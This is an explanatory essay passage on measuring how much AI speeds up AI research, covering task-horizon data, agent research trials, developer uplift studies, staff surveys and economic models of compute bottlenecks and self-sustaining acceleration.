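The tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. A computer could score every task, no task involved working with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource or punished mistakes. At work, somebody may change the goal halfway through, or a careless command may interrupt a colleague's experiment.

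Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates in the table above, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is not far from the pace on tests. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. Two data points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, this pattern would make sense if many short tasks fail for reasons a better model can't fix, such as necessary information missing from the request.

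### Good engineering, rejected research

A research project can fail even when an agent handles most of its parts well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

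They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

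The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but they did none of the research or engineering. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

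Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, many of which were artificial or chosen by hand. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such method worked. Each agent could have another AI review its drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than starting again. They finished with more than half of their model-use budgets unspent.

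Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result. Stronger models have come out since, but in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations that its staff found no more useful.

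A researcher who took over either project would have to choose better data and rerun most of the experiments, so the agents' engineering would save little time. Counting completed tasks would therefore overstate how much useful work the agents did, because the count would include their literature reviews, debugging and experiments whether or not anyone could use the result.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind. If progress comes mainly from improving well-defined scores that people choose, agents that can only do the engineering could still speed it up a lot. If it depends on realizing that an idea has failed and finding a better one, the engineering will matter much less.

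### From half of the tasks to half of the work

Even where agents do finish tasks, a 46% success rate doesn't mean they do 46% of the work. The rate covers only tasks that somebody gave to an agent, and people tend to delegate what they expect to go well. Each attempt also takes some of a person's time, whether or not it succeeds. Let d be the fraction of the work that people delegate, p the agent's success rate, h the hours a task would take a person and c the hours a person spends on instructions and checking. If people redo every failed task from the beginning, then:

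share of human hours saved = d × (p − c/h)

Suppose a team has 100 tasks of 3 hours each and delegates 40 of them to AI agents. The agents complete 46% of those 40, or about 18 tasks, which is 18% of the total and saves the team about 55 hours. Instructions and checking take half an hour per attempt, or 20 hours for all 40. The net saving is 35 hours, about 12% of the original 300.

The formula also shows when delegation isn't worthwhile. With a 79% chance of success on a three-hour task, a person can spend up to 2 hours and 22 minutes on instructions and checking before delegating takes more time than it saves. With a 25% chance, the limit is 45 minutes. Computing power for failed attempts also costs money, and the median OpenAI researcher's agents use $2,400 of computing power a day at list prices.

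Checking takes longest when failures look like successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. If agents fail at 54 of 100 tasks and reviewers catch 90% of the failures, about 5 faulty results pass review along with the 46 good ones, so about one in ten accepted results is wrong. Such a mistake in training code could waste far more than the three hours the agent was meant to save.

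If a program can check the result, the agent can try again with little human involvement. Two independent attempts with a 46% chance each would give a 71% chance of at least one success, although an agent that misunderstands a request once may well do so again. No such program exists for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because proper grading takes experts days. For work like this, a higher success rate might save little time until checking also takes less time.

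The 12% could also be too low, because a failed attempt can still be useful. Suppose the team in the example responds to every failure with a ten-minute hint, and half of the hints lead to a correct result that needs no further checking. The saving then rises from 12% to 21% of the team's hours. The share of tasks that AI completes without help stays at 18%, because tasks that needed a hint don't count.

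## How much faster people work with AI

The team that delegated 40 of its 100 tasks saved 35 of its 300 hours, so its uplift was 300 ÷ 265, or 1.13. That calculation assumes the team kept doing the same tasks, which real teams seldom do. When AI speeds up some kinds of work, people do more of them, which makes it less clear what uplift should measure.

### Time, output and value

Uplift has three common versions, each a ratio between working with AI and working without it:

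time uplift = hours a fixed list of tasks takes without AI ÷ hours it takes with AI

output uplift = units of work finished per week with AI ÷ units finished per week without AI

value uplift = value of a week's work with AI ÷ value of a week's work without AI

The three agree if AI speeds up every task equally, people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, and twice as much work is worth twice as much. Otherwise they can differ widely. In a May note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (code changes submitted for merging into a project). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so goes from four documents and four pull requests a day to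 four documents and eight pull requests.

The work that filled an 8-hour day before AI now takes 6 hours, a time uplift of 1.33. What people now finish in 8 hours with AI would have taken 12 hours without it, a time uplift of 1.5. Time uplift therefore depends on whether the list of tasks dates from before or after AI. To calculate the value of a day's work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root. This assumes that extra code is worth less if the number of documents doesn't also rise. Value then rises from 4 to 5.66, a value uplift of 1.41.

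METR's second example is the same except that a pull request took five hours before AI and now takes one. The table compares the two examples.

| Measure | AI makes pull requests 2 times as fast | AI makes pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time uplift, old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time uplift, new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output uplift, counting pull requests | 2 | 5 |

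*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. In this model, value uplift lies between the two time uplifts. The old list of tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well, while the new list counts all the time that work would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent that long on it. METR cautions that the order can reverse in practice, for instance if people misjudge how much AI helps with each task.

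In the table, the gap between the old and new lists grows as AI improves at one kind of work. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it would have taken before AI would suggest. For example, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Useful work can also inflate the figures if it wouldn't have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If supervising Claude took that engineer a month, the time uplift on this job would be 48. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years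 of an engineer's time.

### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR measured time uplift directly in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on major open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so that any large difference in time comes from the AI.

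Forecasts for the trial were that developers would work 24% to 40% faster with AI, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. The developers took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant to every survey since, because it shows that even experienced people misjudged work they had just finished.

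METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable. The table converts METR's (2026) estimates of changes in task time into uplift.

| Group | Change in time with AI (confidence interval) | Time uplift (confidence interval) |
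|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. They are also probably too low, because more developers now refused to do half of their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse, so the trial lost the developers AI probably sped up the most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

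Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% said they had left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take 5 hours without AI and 4 with it. Together, the ten tasks take 65 hours without AI and 38 with it, an uplift of 1.71. If the developer withholds the one long task, the measured uplift falls to 45 ÷ 36, or 1.25.

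Some selection of this kind had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The slowdown might therefore have been smaller if developers had submitted all their work.

AI agents also made the second trial harder to interpret because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer supervises two agents during the same three hours and records three hours for each, three hours of work count as six. Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

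METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models materially speed developers up, but it called this trial method "now unreliable". It based the conclusion about speed on the likely direction of the bias and on conversations with developers, since neither interval in the second trial rules out a slowdown. The trial supports a modest speedup for these developers in late 2025 and doesn't rule out a large one among the people who refused to take part.

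### What Anthropic's staff believe

The highest published estimates come from staff at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In polls in October, staff reported a figure of 12 times, double what they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

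The March question covers only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes some Cadillac tasks but not those within these projects. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard for an experiment that only needed a simple plot. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. In METR's second example, people who did this would answer 3 when the value uplift was 2.24.

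Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be somewhat below 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it found the overall claim plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong that claim is. On one straightforward reading, it means that Anthropic would be no worse off without its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. Few respondents to a quick poll are likely to have had this comparison in mind.

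*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is METR's most detailed criticism of Anthropic's survey evidence, but it concerns a different survey, the one behind the company's February risk report. It describes a survey of only 16 staff. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so people who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as people who thought it was 45%.

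METR also objected to the wording. Anthropic told respondents that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged people to rate the model as less capable. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

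The March poll had eight times as many respondents and measured uplift as a multiple instead of offering a few broad ranges. But METR's objection about calibration, based on its 2025 trial, still applies, because a larger sample doesn't help if most people err in the same direction. The developers in that trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the March estimate of 4 by the same factor would give slightly under 3. The right correction for Anthropic's staff could be quite different, since they have far more experience with AI and much better models than the developers in the trial had.

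METR's survey of 349 technical workers gives a reason to distrust the largest reported gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. This survey has weaknesses too, including a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email.

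METR gave the October polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't speed up the company by the same amount, Infobae reports. The rise from 4 to 12 is probably exaggerated too. A constant exaggeration would cancel out when the two figures are compared, but the exaggeration probably grows as AI improves. Between METR's two examples, time uplift on new tasks doubles from 1.5 to 3, while value uplift rises by only 59%. Some of the increase in the polls could similarly come from people adding more work that AI does quickly.

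### From lines of code to finished software

Records of output, such as the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, don't depend on anyone's ability to imagine working without AI. Kwa's simplest model for converting that rise into researchers' uplift assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that code and other work contribute equally to research. If the amount of other work stays the same, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. If AI also makes people 1.3 times as fast at everything else, uplift rises to 3.22.

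However, AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, which is near the middle of that range, gives a 4.4-fold rise and lowers the uplift to around 2. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is well above what METR's second trial measured, though Anthropic's staff had later models and none of them could opt out of the count.

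Pull requests are a somewhat better unit than lines of code, because each is meant to make a complete change. A rise in their number measures output uplift only if the baseline is what the developers would have produced without AI in the same period. Even then, developers could double the number by splitting their changes into smaller ones.

Releases, the versions of software that developers publish for others to use, come later in development than merged pull requests. With AI, a team might merge three times as many pull requests as before but publish only 1.5 times as many releases.

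Part of the gap could come from the steps between writing code and publishing it, because somebody still has to review the changes, test them together and decide that a version is ready. Some of the additional code may also be for nice-to-have work that never reaches users. A release count can also understate progress, because a team that publishes every month could put twice as many improvements into each version without publishing more often.

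So the rise in releases would be a strong reason not to treat the threefold rise in pull requests as the team's value uplift, though it would not measure that uplift either. In AI research, the closest equivalent to a release may be a change that a developer adopts in its next model. Counting adopted changes would exclude abandoned experiments and unused tools, though one new training method can matter more than a hundred small fixes.

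### When nobody works without AI

Studies that compare people with and without AI become harder to run as uplift grows. At an uplift of 4, a job that takes eight hours with AI takes 32 without it, and METR would have to pay for those hours. Higher pay and shorter experiments would persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from holding back tasks where AI helps most. METR has also considered assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would solve the same problem but lead more people to refuse to take part.

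Even people willing to work without AI may no longer provide a fair comparison. One Anthropic employee had written no code by hand for about five months. A trial that made such a person work without AI would overstate how much faster they work now than before AI arrived, because part of the measured difference would come from lost practice.

One alternative is to use records of AI use to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. In a February note, METR (2026) describes having a language model do this for 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff, estimating the time an experienced engineer would have needed. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The METR researcher who ran the analysis treats them as a soft upper limit on true uplift. The method costs little and nobody has to give up AI, but it covers only tasks for which people chose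 to use AI, and any error in the model's time estimates carries over to the result.

A more promising approach is to compare a new model with an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

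Participants have less reason to refuse this kind of trial, because everyone gets a capable AI, and they can't hold back tasks. Researchers could link several such comparisons, much as statisticians link price indices. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as an earlier model on the same task, the uplift from the earlier model to Fable 5 would be 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7. Such a chain can measure uplift since a chosen date even if nobody works without AI any more, as long as the old models remain available.

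The pilot's task was to make a program faster, which limits how widely its result applies. Such work gives a clear score that an agent can check for itself, and AI is unusually good at it. In a similar test at Anthropic, Mythos Preview working alone sped up code that trains a small model by an average of 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The gain from a newer model would probably be smaller on a task such as choosing which experiments to run. To apply the result to a whole job, METR would need to test several kinds of task and weight each by the time researchers used to spend on it.

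A trial on fixed tasks can't measure value uplift, because participants can't switch to more useful work. To measure it, a company could give randomly chosen teams a new model a month before the others and let every team choose its own work. People who didn't know which teams had the model could then judge what each team had achieved. METR has proposed related ideas, such as asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become and removing AI access from randomly chosen people for a month.

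With only a few teams, the result would be imprecise, and a company might not want to withhold its best model from half of its researchers. But Anthropic's October polls covered staff who used its most capable internal model, which suggests that some colleagues did not yet have it. If a company already gives staff new models in stages, it could choose at random who gets them first and compare those people with those still waiting, with little extra work.

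## How a share of the work becomes a speed of progress

If every researcher at a company worked twice as fast, its models would probably improve at less than twice the old rate. Some steps would take as long as before, researchers would have to wait for chips to run experiments, and later improvements might be harder to find than earlier ones. Simple formulas from computer science and economics describe each of these effects, and together they convert the share of work AI does into a speed of progress.

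### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of staff time, and AI takes over 90 of those hours and does that part ten times as fast. AI's part now takes 9 hours and people still need 10 for the rest, so the project takes 19 hours and runs 5.3 times as fast. The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who reasoned in the same way in 1967 about programs that run on several processors:

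speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original hours that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. If AI's part took no time, the whole project would go 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. That would be 1.35 times as fast if AI took over 26% of the hours, 2 times as fast at 50%, and 10 times as fast at 90%.

Claude leads 26% of R&D work at Anthropic, but that figure can't be used directly as f. The formula needs a fraction of the hours people spent before AI, while Anthropic's index is based on ratings of pieces of current work, and how those pieces are weighted is unclear. If the work Claude leads made up only 15% of pre-AI hours, the maximum speedup would be 1.18 instead of 1.35. The index also gives no value for s, since Claude can lead a task that still takes a person hours to correct.

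A bigger problem is that Amdahl's law treats everything outside f as unchanged, though Claude also collaborates on most of the work it doesn't lead. With several kinds of work, each with its own fraction f_i and speed s_i, the formula becomes:

speed = 1 ÷ (sum of f_i/s_i)

Suppose AI makes 26% of the work 5 times as fast and another 66% of it 1.5 times as fast, and leaves 8% unchanged. The work as a whole then goes 1.75 times as fast, well above the supposed maximum of 1.35. A small speed-up across most of the work can raise the overall speed more than a much larger one across a quarter of it.

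Amdahl's law also assumes that people need the same mix of tasks as before. If that were strictly true, a team that used to spend half its time coding could at most double its code output, because even instant coding would only double its time for everything else. Kwa points out that this can't describe Anthropic, where merged code per person rose eightfold, or more than fourfold after adjusting for wordier code. People evidently do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, so a realistic formula has to allow one kind of work to partly replace another.

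### Adding computing power for experiments

A training run takes as long as it takes, however quickly someone wrote the code for it. Economists would treat the computing power used for experiments as a second input to research, alongside labour. The simplest formula for combining the two is the Cobb–Douglas function:

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

R is the amount of research done per month, K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, from people and AI together. All three are multiples of their starting values, so 1 means no change. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and no new chips, 5.3 times the labour yields about 2.3 times the research, since 2.3 is roughly the square root of 5.3.

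Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The constant-elasticity function drops that assumption:

R = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, and ρ is a shorthand. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a company with little of one can make up for it with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research can't rise above a ceiling if one of them stays fixed. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas.

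At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. With equal weights and fixed computing power, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L), which is Amdahl's law again, with computing power as the half that AI can't speed up. The table shows the formula's results for several elasticities.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research with 5.3 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 5 times |
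| 0.83 | 2.1 times | About 30 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.3 times | None |
| 2.58 | 2.8 times | None |

The middle column varies much less than the last one. The elasticity is secondary for the speed-ups that people report today, but it would largely determine the speed of progress if AI supplied a thousand times as much labour as people do.

These figures assume that the extra labour takes no chips away from experiments. If running the agents used a fifth of the computing power, K would fall to 0.8, and 5.3 times the labour would yield 2.1 times the research under Cobb–Douglas and 1.4 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

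### What the elasticity might be

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It infers σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy many more chips per employee if it can easily replace staff with chips, but will hardly change the mix if it needs both in fixed proportions.

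Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of σ. In their first model, where the second input is raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. In their second model, that input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, and σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

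The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a calculation costs a tenth of what it used to, but the largest training runs use a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power throughout. If they wanted calculations, they were moving towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. If they wanted large experiments, they were spending more on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't easily replace it with something else.

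Better data might not settle which model is right, and the existing data are poor. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. For research computing power, Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, about OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

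Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers what they would achieve with twice as much of each. Two other figures measure how easily one kind of work replaces another, not how well labour can replace chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other work, assuming that people aren't writing code just because it has become easy. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that AI had made coding 114 times as fast and that Anthropic's researchers now spent only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible.

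### The dispute over a computing-power bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had no good estimate for AI, so in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argue that with a value like that, runaway progress from software alone would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient, and developers would then have to wait for more chips.

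They also observe that, among the fields of software they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress, each around 3 to 4 times a year. That suggests experiments matter, although they admit it can't show whether labour could replace them. They add that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration. They were writing in early 2025, before Anthropic measured its models improving 1.9 times as fast, so the lack of acceleration they describe is now weaker evidence.

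Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research nonprofit, replies that under the factory figure, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about 6 times as fast. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 times implausible, because so much labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failing ones early. A factory has few comparable options. Nobody can yet check this judgement about superhuman researchers, but the objection to borrowing the number is sound. Economists typically estimate such elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the argument about AI applies them to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers, but AI could supply better ones too. In a survey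 of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

Forethought's other main reply is that research needs experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed input also grows. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Forethought responds that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it's weaker against milder versions, because total computing power and the number of researchers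 both grew enormously over the same decade and may have made up for the loss.

Research on the sources of past progress also gives the sceptics some support. According to a February 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger training scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If larger scales do bring larger gains, small experiments could miss some of the best ideas, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the full benefit of the ideas it found.

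Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop the later ones. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips) by 100,000 within a year. Erdil and Barnett call this unlikely but don't rule it out, so the two sides differ less in their conclusions than in their arguments.

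### Diminishing returns to research

The formulas so far give the amount of research done per month. Progress also depends on how much research each improvement takes, and that tends to rise. Tadepalli gives two examples of discoveries that brought large gains but can't be made again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

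Suppose AI does all of the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes 3 times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. AI does 100% of the research in both cases, but progress accelerates in the first and slows in the second.

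Limited computing power makes acceleration even harder. In a Cobb–Douglas model that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power produces only 1.41 times as much research. The doubling that needed 1.5 times the work would then take nearly 13 months instead of 9, and progress would slow down.

Whitfill and Wu combine the two effects in one equation:

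improvement in algorithms per year = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, R is research from the constant-elasticity formula, and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. φ describes how past progress affects the search for more. When φ is below 1, a given amount of research produces smaller percentage gains as the algorithms improve.

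Once AI can fully replace human researchers, the condition for explosive growth with no new chips depends on σ. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, as in Cobb–Douglas, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, which is harder to satisfy. If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1, because research eventually reaches a ceiling. But with φ above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

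### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short. They also drop the usual assumption that AI first has to automate everything. Self-sustaining acceleration, in their definition, means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. This happens when:

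return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The first factor is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is set at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

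Almost no direct evidence exists for the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be to keep up the pace of progress. They get about 0.15, or 15% more research for each extra point on the index. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate doubles the amount of research, just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

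They then compare this threshold with the productivity gains so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive, as the staff estimated in March 2026, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

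The margin is too narrow to be reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing the first factor alone to match that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But the multiple of 4 applies to people's output, and research also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a formula, also used by Kwa, in which the speed of R&D rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a fourfold gain in people's output then makes research 2.1 times as fast, or 5% per point, which is below either threshold.

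An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If staff productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the latest gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called the calculation very loose and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli approaches the same question by asking whether two kinds of progress are both fast enough. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks, and each chip has to supply more AI labour on the tasks AI can already do. Both are needed because extra copies of an AI can't do tasks that are beyond it, and an AI that can do everything has little effect if the company can run only a few copies. Using past trends, Tadepalli finds that the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough, with an estimated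 return of 3.45 where anything above 1 suffices. Labour per chip is borderline at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Software alone produces a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the odds would be lower if the sceptics are right that it is a bottleneck.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot can pick everything within reach, but a second robot of the same height adds little once the low branches are bare. They similarly expect growth to come in spurts. If code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. If a model's training has two steps that cost the same, making one free only halves the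 total cost. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other step too.

### The first half of the tasks and the last tenth

Under Amdahl's law, automating the last tasks raises speed far more than automating the first ones. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Whether AI progress speeds up in the same way depends on how easily labour and computing power can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution). The table assumes that all tasks have equal weight, the number of chips is fixed and the AI does its part instantly.

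| Share of original hours AI takes over | Speed of the staff | Speed of research, σ = 1 | Speed of research, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

With an elasticity of 1, automating the first half of the tasks raises the speed of research by only 40%, while going from 90% to 99% more than triples it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first half raises it by a third and the step from 90% to 99% by about 9%. With the lower elasticity, a company that had automated half of its staff's work would already have a third of the speed-up it could ever get without more chips, and one that had automated 90% would have about four-fifths.

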